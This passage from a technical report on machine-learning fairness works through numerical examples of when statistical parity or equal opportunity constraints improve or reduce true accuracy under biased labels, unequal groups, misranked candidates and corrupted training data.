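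These results all apply to a learner that can choose any possible rule. A firm that uses a short checklist, for example, has fewer rules to choose from, and the best of them may not be a threshold on the true probability. For this case, Sharma and Deshpande assume that the best available rule satisfies equal opportunity and is robust, meaning that it stays the best when the label probabilities change by a small amount, ε. When flips are the only bias, their condition for recovery simplifies to rν ≤ ε. Robustness alone would guarantee recovery only for ν ≤ ε, so the constraint again raises the guaranteed limit on ν by a factor of 1/r.

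### Missing people and the choice of where to measure parity

Blum and Stangl's objection to parity is sound when people are missing from the data. In their counterexample, the data omit half of group B's qualified people. If each group has 1,000 people and half of them have strong files, B's sample has 250 strong files and 500 weak ones. Every label is correct, so the software would learn the right rule without any constraint. Parity excludes that rule because the rule selects half of A's sample but only a third of B's.

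The best fit that satisfies parity on the sample selects half of each group, which in B means all 250 strong files and 125 of the 500 weak ones. Applied to the full population, the rule selects a quarter of B's unqualified people, and true accuracy falls from 100% to about 94%. It also creates a disparity where there was none, selecting 50% of A and 62.5% of B. If B's sample were larger than A's, the software would instead lower A's selection rate to one third and reject a third of A's qualified people.

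Sharma and Deshpande's theorem seems to contradict this example. With no residual error and no flips, u is 1 and l is 0, so both of their conditions hold and parity should recover h*. They state the theorem for the biased data, but in the proof they compute selection rates over the original mix of features and weight the groups by their original shares. This amounts to measuring parity on the population, where h* does select half of each group. The theorem therefore applies to a firm that learns label probabilities from the biased file but compares selection rates among all applicants, not to a firm that has only the file. If the only bias is flipped labels, this distinction doesn't matter, because the file and the population contain the same people.

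Favier and colleagues draw the same distinction using a different approach. They start with a fair world in which the groups have equal shares of positives, and examine how biasing the data affects the measured disparity of a model that gives everyone's true probability. Under label bias, the disparity stays at zero. But if positives are less likely than negatives to stay in one group's data, and the other group has no such bias or the opposite one, the people who remain in the first group have a lower average predicted probability, even though the model is exactly right. Favier and colleagues prove that this disparity persists as the data grow, unless the features carry no information about the label. Forcing the disparity on the sample to zero therefore moves the predictor away from the fair model.

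They use this to explain a result in the simulations by Wick and colleagues. Under sampling bias, models did badly when parity was measured on the biased data, but one still did well when parity was measured on a separate, unbiased set of people. That set had no labels, which parity does not require. For example, a firm may have ratings only for the people it interviewed but still have everyone's application, which is enough to compare selection rates properly.

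Parity can improve true accuracy even when it is measured on the biased sample. In Blum and Stangl's example of missing people, δ is one third, h* selects half of each group, and only a third of B's positives remain in the data. If the groups are of equal size, the unconstrained predictor rejects everyone in B and has a true accuracy of 58.3%. Parity on the sample restores h*'s decisions for B but rejects too many people in A, which gives a true accuracy of 65.3%. Equal opportunity, or parity measured on the population, recovers h* and its accuracy of 66.7%.

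### Errors in the other group's labels

So far, managers have erred only by marking qualified members of group B as unqualified. They may instead mark unqualified members of group A as qualified. Liao and Naghizadeh found that a rule trained to satisfy equal opportunity on the biased labels still satisfies it on the correct labels under the first error, but not under the second. A rule trained to satisfy parity still satisfies it under either error.

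This matters for accuracy too. Suppose each group has 500 strong and 500 weak files, no residual error, and correct labels in B, but managers rate 100 of A's weak files suitable. The unconstrained software still classifies everyone correctly, because only 20% of A's weak files have a suitable rating. Parity changes nothing, since the software already selects half of each group. Measured against the managers' ratings, however, the correct rule finds only 500 of A's 600 "suitable" people, or 83%, and all of B's. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, so the managers' favouritism towards A leads the best fit to reject one in six of B's qualified people, and true accuracy falls to about 96%.

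With A's unqualified people marked as qualified at a rate ω and no other bias, the argument about raising both selection rates gives a mirror image of the earlier condition. Parity recovers h* exactly when

1 − 2δ > 2(1 − r)(1 − δ)ω.

Group A's share now replaces group B's, and the risk is now that the software selects everyone. Blum and Stangl's preference for equal opportunity therefore depends on the direction of the label errors. The next table shows whether h* passes each test on the biased data in their model, with one kind of bias at a time. If h* passes, it must still fit the labels better than the other predictors that pass.

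| Bias | Parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives in B marked negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negatives in A marked positive | Yes | No | No |
| Positives missing from B's data | Only if measured on the population | Yes | Yes |

Liao and Naghizadeh also flipped labels in two real datasets, Adult and a German credit dataset, and fitted a straight line to each constraint's violation against the flip rate. When they marked low-earning men in Adult as high earners, the slope was 0.544 for equal opportunity and 0.001 for parity. In the German data, where people over 30 were the advantaged group, the equal opportunity violation rose less than the theory predicts, with a slope of 0.007. They attribute this mainly to the small number of unqualified people over 30 who could be mislabeled, about 15% of the dataset.

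Parity is robust to biased labels because it ignores them, but this doesn't help when the features are wrong. If a test understates the ability of B's members in the training data but not later, a cutoff that equalises selection rates in training will not equalise them afterwards. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that such errors generally break parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity and equal false positive rates can still hold if the errors don't affect the people whose rates the constraint compares. In a simulation, they lowered the measured scores of only B's qualified members. Parity and equal opportunity failed, but equal false positive rates held because they depend only on unqualified people.

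## When the groups truly differ

In the examples so far, h*, the optimal predictor of the true target, has selected the same share of each group. But real groups can differ in what a firm wants to predict, for example because their members went to different schools. Parity then makes it impossible to recover h*, even when every label is correct. The constraint can still raise true accuracy if it causes less error than the biased labels do. Two examples, one with a yes-or-no target and one with a numerical target, show how large the true gap between groups can be before parity lowers accuracy. Both derivations are original to this report.

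### A yes-or-no target

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and that 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified. As before, the qualified applicants are exactly those with strong files, and the managers rate 60% of B's qualified applicants as unsuitable. A then has 300 strong files, all rated suitable. B has 120, of which 48 are rated suitable and 72 unsuitable.

Without a constraint, the software selects everyone in A with a strong file and nobody in B, because most of B's strong files were rated unsuitable. It is wrong about the 120 qualified people in B and right about everyone else, so its true accuracy is 88%.

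Under parity, it selects the same share of each group, taking strong files first. Each extra percentage point adds six people from A and four from B. What that does to the fit with the ratings depends on how many people the software has already selected:

- **Up to 30%**, all ten people have strong files. The six from A add six correct predictions, and the four from B lose 0.2 each on average, for a net gain of 5.2.
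- **From 30% to 50%**, B has no strong files left. The six from A still add six correct predictions, but the four from B have weak files and lose four, for a net gain of 2.
- **Above 50%**, all ten people have weak files, for a net loss of 10.

The best fit therefore selects half of each group. In B, that means all 120 qualified people and 80 unqualified ones. Those 80 are the only mistakes, so true accuracy is 92%, four points higher than without the constraint.

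Now suppose only 60 people in B (15%) are qualified. The unconstrained software rejects all 60, and its true accuracy is 94%. Under parity, the best fit still selects half of each group, so it takes 200 people from B, 140 of them unqualified, and true accuracy falls to 86%.

If a share q of B is qualified, the unconstrained software makes 400q mistakes and the constrained software makes 400(0.5 − q). The two counts are equal when q is 0.25, half of A's share.

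| Share of B qualified | True accuracy without parity | True accuracy under parity | Proxy accuracy without parity | Proxy accuracy under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| 30% | 88% | 92% | 95.2% | 84.8% |
| 25% | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| 15% | 94% | 86% | 97.6% | 82.4% |

Proxy accuracy falls in every row, whether parity helps or not.

The break-even point applies only if the bias is strong enough to change decisions. At a flip rate of 0.4, the unconstrained software would already classify everyone correctly. With 30% of B qualified, parity would lower true accuracy from 100% to 92%.

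The 25% break-even point also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Without parity, the firm turns away 120 qualified people, and with it, the firm hires 80 unqualified ones. If hiring an unqualified person is twice as bad as turning away a qualified one, the break-even point rises to 33%, so parity does harm when 30% of B is qualified.

The relative sizes of the groups determine which group's applicants the software misjudges. If B made up 60% of the applicants, each percentage point added to the selection rate between 30% and 50% would add four qualified people from A and six unqualified people from B, so the software would select only 30% of each group. It would select no unqualified people but reject 80 of A's 200 qualified applicants. True accuracy would still rise from 82% to 92%.

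Better labels would not remove the loss that parity causes here. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) proved in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* that if the two groups are weighted equally, the average accuracy of a predictor that satisfies parity cannot exceed one minus half the true gap in qualification rates. With 30% of B qualified, the true gap is 20 points, so the limit is 90%. The constrained software reaches this limit, with 100% accuracy in A and 80% in B.

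Equal opportunity does better than statistical parity in this example. The rule that selects every strong file selects everyone rated suitable in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels. It also fits those labels best, and its true accuracy is 100% whether 30% or 15% of B is qualified. This advantage depends on the files fully determining who is qualified. With a residual error of 0.2, a rule that correctly selects half of A and 30% of B would find 80% of A's qualified people but only 63% of B's, so equal opportunity would exclude it, as statistical parity does.

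### A numerical target

Now suppose the firm predicts a number, such as how well an applicant would perform on a scale of 0 to 100, and measures mistakes by squared error. Supervisors' scores are right on average for A but b points too low for everyone in B. The true average is g points higher in A than in B, and B's share of the population is r. A predictor that learns from these scores, and is otherwise right, is correct for A and b points too low for B. Compared with the best possible predictor, its mean squared error is higher by

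rb².

The numerical counterpart of parity used here requires the average prediction to be the same in both groups. The best fit to the scores under this constraint keeps the differences between people within each group and moves each group's average to the overall average of the recorded scores. The recorded gap between the groups is g + b, so this lowers A's predictions by r(g + b) and raises B's by (1 − r)(g + b). B's predictions started b points too low, so they end up (1 − r)g − rb points too high. The added error is now

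(1 − r) × r²(g + b)² + r × [(1 − r)g − rb]²,

which simplifies to

r²b² + r(1 − r)g².

The unconstrained predictor's error, rb², equals r²b² + r(1 − r)b². The constrained predictor's error is the same except that the second term has g² in place of b², so the constraint helps exactly when g is smaller in size than b. Both predictors get the overall average wrong by rb, so they differ only in how far off they are on the gap between the groups, which is b without the constraint and g with it.

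The table shows the results when B is 30% of the population and the supervisors underrate it by 10 points.

| True gap | Recorded gap | Added error without the constraint | Added error with equal averages | Shift in A's predictions from the truth | Shift in B's predictions from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 9 | −3 | −3 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 14.25 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| 12 | 22 | 30 | 39.24 | −6.6 | +5.4 |

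Even when the groups don't truly differ, everyone's prediction remains 3 points too low. The constraint makes the groups' average predictions equal but doesn't specify what that average should be. The error doesn't matter if the firm only ranks applicants, but it does if the firm uses the predictions to set pay.

The constraint can improve accuracy even when the groups truly differ. If B really does have the lower average and the supervisors exaggerate the difference, requiring equal averages helps when less than half of the recorded gap is real. In the yes-or-no example, the limit is 62.5%, because at the break-even point the true gap is 25 points and the recorded gap is 40.

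### From biased labels to parity

Evidence of label bias alone does not show that parity will make predictions more accurate. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The labels are wrong more often for one group than for the other.
2. The errors are large enough to change the predictor's decisions.
3. The true gap between the groups is small compared with the gap that the biased labels produce in the predictions.
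4. Among the rules that satisfy parity, the one that best fits the biased labels selects mostly the right people.

Researchers can support the claim that the labels are biased by studying how people produced them, but they may still learn nothing about the size of the true gap between groups. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American university admissions test, work differently for African-American students. This casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability, but a test can understate a real difference, exaggerate one or create one where none exists. The paper also points out that bias may come on top of true differences, and that people who believe the data are biased often assume the groups are equal because they know so little about the underlying trait.

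The premise about the true gap also applies to the best predictor's selection rates, which can differ between equally qualified groups. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, 40% of each is qualified, and every label is correct. The features identify exactly who is qualified in A but carry no information about B, where everyone has a 40% chance of being qualified. The best predictor selects 40% of A and nobody in B, and its accuracy is 80%. Under parity, the best predictor selects 40% of each group, choosing at random in B, and accuracy falls to 76%. Blum and Stangl's model excludes this case by assumption.

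### Equal groups or accurate data

Friedler and colleagues distinguish each trait that a decision should depend on from its measurement, much as one distinguishes a true target from its proxy. They call the traits the construct space and the measurements the observed space. Nobody can see the construct space directly, so anyone who wants to guarantee a fair decision has to assume something about it. The paper describes two such assumptions.

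The first is "what you see is what you get", which holds that the measurements reflect the underlying traits with little distortion. If so, the recorded gaps between groups are real, and there is no need to impose parity to correct the labels. The second is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have almost the same distribution of the underlying traits. If so, any substantial gap in the records must come from how people measured those traits.

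Yeom and Tschantz proved that if the groups are equal, every perfectly accurate predictor satisfies parity, and that if the labels are right, every perfectly accurate predictor satisfies equalised odds. But real predictors are rarely perfect, and the best imperfect predictor can violate parity even when the groups are equal, as the example with uninformative features shows.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that people who disagree about whether to treat similar individuals alike or to compare groups disagree about which of these assumptions is true. Favier and colleagues use "we're all equal" for a different assumption, that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. The groups can still differ overall under that assumption, because they can have different features.

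Recent work has begun to state such assumptions openly. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* assumes that the data come from an unbiased distribution and that group-dependent errors then corrupt the labels. It attributes part of the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy to not distinguishing what is observed from the construct it is meant to measure.

### Arguments for and against equal groups

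Wick and colleagues argue that it is reasonable in many situations to assume the groups are equal. They find it easy to believe that race, gender and religion have no bearing on a person's intelligence, potential or qualifications. If so, a predictor that selects the groups at different rates must be wrong about at least one of them, so it could be made more accurate.

However, *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) distinguishes innate potential from the abilities people go on to realise, and calls the unequal effect of their circumstances "life's bias". If a firm wants to know who can do the job now, equal potential doesn't establish that the true gap is zero unless the groups also had similar chances to learn.

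The case for equality is stronger when there is specific evidence that the records exaggerate a difference. Yeom and Tschantz consider predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. The label shows only whether the police caught the person again, and there is evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. In their other example, a university records whether students graduate within six years, but some groups may have more members who graduate later. Both examples give good reason to think the true gap is smaller than the recorded one, but not that it is zero.

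Critics can point to targets on which groups plainly differ. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of physical strength, where a model required to predict strength at equal rates for men and women could be too inaccurate to use. They also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had discarded the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores. Under the ruling, such a gap does not by itself give an employer a lawful reason to discard the results.

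*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections to parity, that it disregards merit and that it reduces efficiency. It cites a review by Holzer and Neumark that found the empirical case against affirmative action on efficiency grounds "weak at best". This is some evidence that favouring a disadvantaged group need not reduce efficiency, but it bears only indirectly on parity because affirmative action covers many policies besides equal selection rates.

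The assumption also has a moral version. Friedler and colleagues explain that someone may accept that groups differ but want decisions to treat them as equal, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They note that both versions lead to the same mathematics. The distinction still matters for a claim about accuracy. If 30% of B and 50% of A can do the job, treating the groups as equal for moral reasons changes the target from who can do the job to who could have done it with the same schooling. The share of B who can do the job now is still 30%. Parity may therefore improve accuracy on the new target while reducing it on the original one, and a firm should be clear about which target it means.

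### When part of the gap is real

Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a hybrid in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The corresponding constraint allows selection rates to differ by up to α times the recorded gap, so α = 0 gives parity.

In the yes-or-no example with 30% of B qualified, the managers rated 50% of A and 12% of B as suitable. The recorded gap is 38 points and the true gap is 20, so α is about 0.53. If the selection rates may differ by at most 20 points, the software that best fits the ratings selects 50% of A and 30% of B. These are exactly the qualified people, so true accuracy is 100%, compared with 92% under parity.

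The paper proves that setting α below its true value limits the accuracy any predictor can reach, while setting it above that value can let the predictor exaggerate the true gap.

A rough guess at the true gap can be safer than assuming that the whole recorded gap is false. In the numerical example, requiring a gap of d between the average predictions gives an added error of r²b² + r(1 − r)(d − g)². If the firm halves the recorded gap, the added errors for true gaps of 0, 5 and 12 are 14.25, 10.3 and 9.2. All three are well below the added error of 30 without a constraint, whereas removing the gap entirely makes predictions worse than having no constraint when the true gap is 12. When the groups really are equal, halving the gap gives a larger error than removing it, 14.25 instead of 9.

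One proposal is to set α through social research and public dialogue. Dialogue can help decide what a predictor should aim at, but how much of a recorded gap is real is a factual question that may not be answerable from the training data alone.

### Does the result assume its conclusion?

An obvious objection is that the argument is circular, because it assumes that the true labels satisfy parity and then concludes that requiring predictors to satisfy parity brings predictions closer to the truth. Wick and colleagues make the groups equal in their simulations, and they themselves acknowledge that their claim can appear to beg the question.

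They reply that many inaccurate predictors also satisfy parity. For example, a classifier that decides at random selects both groups at the same rate. Knowing that the right predictor satisfies parity doesn't guarantee that a search among predictors that do will find it, especially since the search uses biased labels, which lead it away from the right predictor. In their view, the assumption means only that fairness might improve accuracy.

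The reply is correct but incomplete. In the example where B made up 90% of the applicants, the right rule satisfied parity, yet imposing parity lowered true accuracy from 55% to 50%. This could not happen if the assumption already contained the conclusion. The examples with unequal groups provide a second answer to the objection. When 30% of B is qualified, the true labels violate parity, but imposing parity still raises true accuracy.

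But neither point is a reason to believe that the true gap is small in a particular case. The paper compares its assumptions to those of a statistical significance test, which the person applying the test must check. It also acknowledges that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the groups differ.

### Ideal distributions that always exist

The theorem of Dutta and colleagues may not solve this problem, although it guarantees an "ideal" distribution without a trade-off. They measure how well the features separate positives from negatives in each group using Chernoff information, which indicates roughly how small the best classifier's error can be. If separability differs, the best classifiers for the two groups miss positives at different rates, and equalizing those rates lowers accuracy in at least one group.

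In their numerical example, unqualified people in the privileged group score 0 on an exam on average, and qualified people score 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is qualified. The best cutoff is midway between the averages, which is 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. These cutoffs miss about 2.3% of the privileged group's qualified people and 6.7% of the other group's.

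Equal opportunity requires the two rates to match. If the privileged group's cutoff stays at 2, the other group's must fall to 2. This lets in more unqualified people, so accuracy in that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

The theorem then constructs new distributions for the disadvantaged group, for which the lower cutoff is optimal. In the example, this means supposing that the group's unqualified members would score 0 on average instead of 1. A cutoff of 2 is then optimal, with an accuracy of 97.7%, and both groups have the same rate of missed positives, so there is no longer a trade-off.

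But the only reason to suppose that unqualified people would score lower is that it makes the cutoff optimal. The construction works for any data that meet the theorem's conditions, including data that describe the world correctly, so we cannot use it to determine whether the data are biased. The ideal distribution is also not unique, as the paper acknowledges. A cutoff of 2 would also be optimal if the unqualified people scored 1, as recorded, and the qualified people scored 3 instead of 4. Accuracy would be lower in this second imaginary world than in the first. The paper suggests choosing the ideal distribution closest to the given data, but those data may be biased, so closeness to them is not evidence that the distribution describes the world correctly.

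The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct, so it has little bearing on biased labels. If the problem is instead that the features are less informative about one group, the paper suggests collecting better features, which can raise accuracy on the actual target without any assumption about an ideal target.

### When the labels hide a true difference

Biased labels can also make groups look more alike than they are. Favier and colleagues describe an American health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It used the cost of people's care as a measure of how much care they needed. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score.

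In a hypothetical example, a hospital offers extra care to patients who need it. Group A has 600 patients, 30% of whom need the care, and group B has 400, 50% of whom need it. The hospital's records are correct for group A but miss 40% of the patients in group B who need care, so they show a 30% rate of need in both groups. As in the hiring example, each patient's features determine whether they need care.

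Without a constraint, the software selects all the patients in B who need care, because 60% of them are recorded as needing it. It selects 30% of A and 50% of B and is right about everyone. Under parity, selecting more than 30% of each group would mean adding patients from A who don't need care, so the software stops at 30%. It leaves out 80 of the 200 patients in B who need care, and true accuracy falls from 100% to 92%. An auditor who compared recorded need and selection rates would find that each is the same in both groups.

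If the records missed 60% of B's need instead, the unconstrained software would select nobody in B, and parity would raise true accuracy from 80% to 92%. But the same number of patients, 80, would still go without care.

The formula for numerical targets also applies here, with g below zero. Suppose B's true average need is 12 points higher than A's and the records understate B's need by 10. The recorded gap is then 2 points, in the right direction. Requiring equal averages removes that gap and raises the added error from 30 to 39.24. If the true difference were 10 points, the records would show no gap, so the constraint would change nothing and the added error would stay at 30.

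## When parity selects the wrong people within a group

In nearly all the examples so far, the software has ranked the members of group B correctly, even when it selected too few or too many of them. Uniform flips preserve this ranking. But if the managers' errors depend on something else in the file, an unqualified applicant can be more likely to get a positive label than a qualified one. Parity can then lower true accuracy even when the groups are equally qualified.

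### An example with referrals

In this invented example, 100 people apply from each group. The 50 with strong files are qualified and the 50 with weak files are not. The managers rate everyone in A correctly. In B, they favour applicants whom a current employee has referred, although a referral is unrelated to competence. The software's inputs are the group, the file and the referral.

| Applicants in B | Number | Qualified | Chance of a suitable rating |
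|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file, referral | 25 | 25 | 60% |
| Strong file, no referral | 25 | 25 | 20% |
| Weak file, referral | 25 | 0 | 40% |
| Weak file, no referral | 25 | 0 | 0% |

A referral raises the chance of a suitable rating by 40 percentage points, while a strong file raises it by only 20, so unqualified people with a referral rank above qualified people without one.

Without a constraint, the software selects A's 50 strong files. In B it selects only the 25 strong files with a referral, because no other kind of applicant has a chance above one half. It misses 25 qualified people, so its true accuracy is 87.5%.

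Under parity, the software again adds people in pairs, one from each group. The next people from B have weak files and referrals. Selecting one of them reduces the number of correct predictions, measured against the ratings, by 0.2 on average, but selecting a person with a strong file from A increases it by one, so the software selects half of each group. All 25 people it adds from B are unqualified, and it still rejects 25 qualified people.

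| Rule | Selected in A | Selected in B | Proxy accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit without a constraint | 50 | 25 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Best fit under parity | 50 | 50 | 85% | 75% |
| h* | 50 | 50 | 80% | 100% |

Imposing parity makes the predictions worse, even though h* satisfies parity and the unconstrained software violates it. Parity corrects how many people the software selects from B, but the ranking within B still follows the ratings. No other cutoff for B would recover h* either, because any cutoff low enough to admit strong files without a referral also admits weak files with a referral.

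The firm could not detect this from the totals, because the managers rate 50% of A and 30% of B suitable, just as they did in the example with trade certificates and a flip rate of 0.4. In that example, parity raised true accuracy from 65% to 80%.

Equal opportunity does even worse here. Measured against the ratings, h* selects all of A's "suitable" people but only 20 of B's 30, so h* violates the constraint. The best-fitting classifier that satisfies the constraint selects everyone in B with a referral, including 25 of the 30. To match that rate in A, it must reject one in six of A's qualified people, and true accuracy falls to 70.8%. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, cites several experiments in which parity constraints on noisy labels reduced accuracy for groups whose labels had no noise.

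Parity can still improve accuracy when some people are misranked. Suppose only 10 of B's 50 unqualified people have a referral. Parity then adds those 10 people and 15 qualified people without referrals, and true accuracy rises from 87.5% to 90%. In this example, parity raises accuracy as long as most of the people it adds are qualified, so at most 12 unqualified people can have referrals.

### When a cutoff for each group is enough

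Many fairness methods assume, often implicitly, that bias leaves the ranking within each group intact. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, examined several such assumptions. One is that any change that fits the data better within a single group is also an improvement by fair standards. Another is that a fair decision only needs a different cutoff for each group.

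For yes-or-no labels, Favier and Calders prove that cutoffs on the biased probabilities can reproduce every optimal decision if and only if two conditions hold. Within each group, a person with a higher fair probability must never have a lower biased one. Any label that is certain under the biased probabilities must also be certain under the fair ones. The referral example breaks the first condition. Earlier work had proved that separate cutoffs give the best fair model, but Favier and Calders call this conclusion tautological because "best" in that work means the best fit to the biased data.

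They also give an example of bias between two members of the favoured group. A model that favours men scores two men's CVs, one written in the first person and the other in the third. It may score the second higher because each "he" makes the writer's gender easier to detect. Correcting this would mean ranking the first man above the second, which a single cutoff for all men cannot do.

The opposite assumption can be reasonable when evaluators are trying to be accurate. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of group bias allows. If the bias is a violation of parity, then under this assumption it multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, so their ranking stays the same. The managers in the referral example don't satisfy this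 assumption, because they make 40 mistakes in B on average, when wrongly rejecting 20 qualified people would have produced the same gap in the ratings.

### Evaluators whose bias varies with the file

Real evaluators can be harsher on some members of a group than on others. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, cite a study of peer review for a Swedish fellowship in which women with no affiliation to the evaluating committee received significantly lower scores than other women, and lower scores than unaffiliated men. A quota for women that relies on these scores would tend to favour women affiliated with the committee.

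In the paper's model, evaluators multiply each candidate's true value by a factor below one for every disadvantaged group the candidate belongs to. True values have the same distribution in every group. Under general conditions, quotas for whole groups cannot raise the total true value of the people selected to what unbiased evaluators would achieve, and in one family of cases even the best such quotas reach only eight-ninths of it. Quotas for each combination of groups, roughly in proportion to its size, can come arbitrarily close to that total.

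The same remedy works in the referral example. Suppose the firm requires equal selection rates for three groups: all of A, B's applicants with a referral, and B's applicants without one. Strong files rank above weak ones in both parts of B, at 60% against 40% with a referral and 20% against zero without one. The best fit then selects the strong half of each group, so true accuracy is 100%. This works only if the firm knows that referrals distort the ratings and the two parts of B are equally qualified.

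### Labels that measure something else

Misranking can also arise without a prejudiced evaluator, when the label measures something other than the target, as when health spending stands in for illness. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), the label is arrest and the target is criminal behaviour. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, but a model that predicts arrests can rank them as the higher risk.

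Suppose that police make an arrest for half of all offences in one area and a fifth in another, and that one person in each area has been arrested twice. Those arrests suggest that the first person has committed about four offences and the second about ten. If the average is six, and people's future offending falls halfway between their past and the average, the first person will commit five more offences and the second eight. But the expected arrests are 2.5 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so a model trained on arrests wrongly ranks the first person as the higher risk. If both people belong to the same racial group, parity between racial groups would not correct this error.

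The size of the error may also depend on the crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites evidence that white offenders are somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. But it warns that many risk tools count arrests for any new crime, including drug crimes, and so may give biased estimates. If so, a single correction for each racial group would not suit every kind of defendant.

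Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that an additional feature can make predictions of the true target worse. Suppose that, among people who are alike in all the other features, the prediction that uses the additional feature has a zero or negative correlation with the true target. Then leaving the feature out does not increase the mean squared error, and usually reduces it. The firm can measure how the feature relates to the proxy, but usually has to make assumptions about how it relates to the true target.

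Referrals meet this condition because the file already determines who is qualified. Without referrals, the software correctly ranks B's strong files above its weak ones, giving them a 40% and a 20% chance of a suitable rating, respectively. The mean squared error in B, measured against competence, falls from 0.24 to 0.20. But both chances are below one half, so without a constraint the software now rejects everyone in B. The table shows the true accuracy of its decisions.

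| | Software uses referrals | Software ignores referrals |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.5% | 75% |
| Parity | 75% | 100% |

Removing the referral corrects the ranking, and parity corrects the number selected. Making both changes recovers h*. Either one alone lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, so a firm that tested them separately would reject both.

### Fairness methods that change the ranking

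Some fairness methods reorder people within a group, though this is rarely intended. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, trained neural networks on five datasets and compared each network's original ranking with the ranking after applying a fairness method. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. It equals 1 for identical rankings and is close to 0 for unrelated ones.

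Methods that only adjusted decisions after training left the scores, and so the ranking, unchanged. Every method that changed the training data or the training itself altered the ranking. In the Adult income data, a method designed to preserve the order within groups still reversed roughly one in seven pairs of women (tau = 0.73) and one in eight pairs of men (tau = 0.76).

The most extreme result in Adult came from a method that learns a new representation of the data without information about gender. Its tau was 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men, so the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. Within each gender, it ranked a high earner above a low earner only about half the time, no better than chance. Yet selection rates for men and women differed by only half a percentage point, and accuracy fell from 80.6% to just 76.6%. Accuracy stayed that high because the network rejected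 99.5% of people, and about 76% of people in the data are not high earners. A method can therefore score well on parity and tolerably on accuracy while ranking people almost at random.

Reordering can also improve the ranking. Another method trained the network against an adversary that predicted each person's gender. In Adult, this raised the chance of ranking a high earner above a low earner from 81% to 83% among women and from 83% to 84% among men. But Goethals and colleagues assumed that the recorded labels were correct. In the referral example, moving qualified people without a referral to their proper place would worsen the fit to the ratings and leave the selection rates unchanged, so the firm could not tell from either measure that the new order was better.

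### Arbitrary corruption

Managers who favour referrals produce one pattern of errors. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked how much damage any pattern could do. In their model, each record has a probability α, below one half, of being open to tampering. An adversary who knows the data and the learning method can replace the features, group and label of those records with anything. Because this is the worst case, a guarantee that holds here also covers accidental errors of the same extent.

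They prove that for some sets of available rules, every learning method is vulnerable. If r is the smaller group's share, there is a population and an adversary for which, at least half the time, the chosen rule does worse than another available rule by at least these amounts:

extra error = the smaller of α / (1 − α) and 2r(1 − r)

extra gap in selection rates = the smaller of α / (2r(1 − r)(1 − α)) and 1.

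If the adversary can alter 1% of the records, the extra error is about one percentage point. The extra gap in selection rates is about 6 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population and 26 points if it is 2%. Collecting more data does not reduce the extra error or the extra gap.

The proof uses two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people, and each population has its own best rule. The adversary adds records that make the two datasets look identical. A learning method cannot distinguish the populations, so it must often return the wrong rule for at least one of them.

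A second theorem shows that the adversary can sometimes widen the gap by α / (2r), up to a maximum of 1, without reducing accuracy. Testing the rule's accuracy, even on clean data, would not reveal the problem. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, with enough data, simple learning methods come within a constant factor of the limits, so the limits could be tightened by at most that factor.

These results apply to a learner that must choose one of the available rules without modifying it. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, also allow randomised rules. For each group, such a rule usually follows an ordinary rule, but with probability p it ignores that rule and instead selects the person with probability q.

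For example, suppose B is 2% of the population, the best rule selects half of each group, and the adversary controls 1% of the records. If the adversary turns all of those records into members of B whom the rule selects, the rule appears to select 67% of B. It now violates parity, and the other available rules may be far worse. A randomised version of the rule can reject a quarter of the members of B it would have selected, which brings the apparent rate back to 50%. This changes decisions for only 0.25% of the population.

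In general, a randomised rule can satisfy parity on the corrupted data while changing no more than a fraction 2α / (1 − α) of the best rule's decisions. The table shows how α affects the worst-case loss of accuracy relative to the best rule that satisfies the same constraint on clean data.

| Constraint | Worst-case loss with randomised rules |
|---|---|
| Parity | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
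| Equalised odds | Does not shrink as α shrinks |

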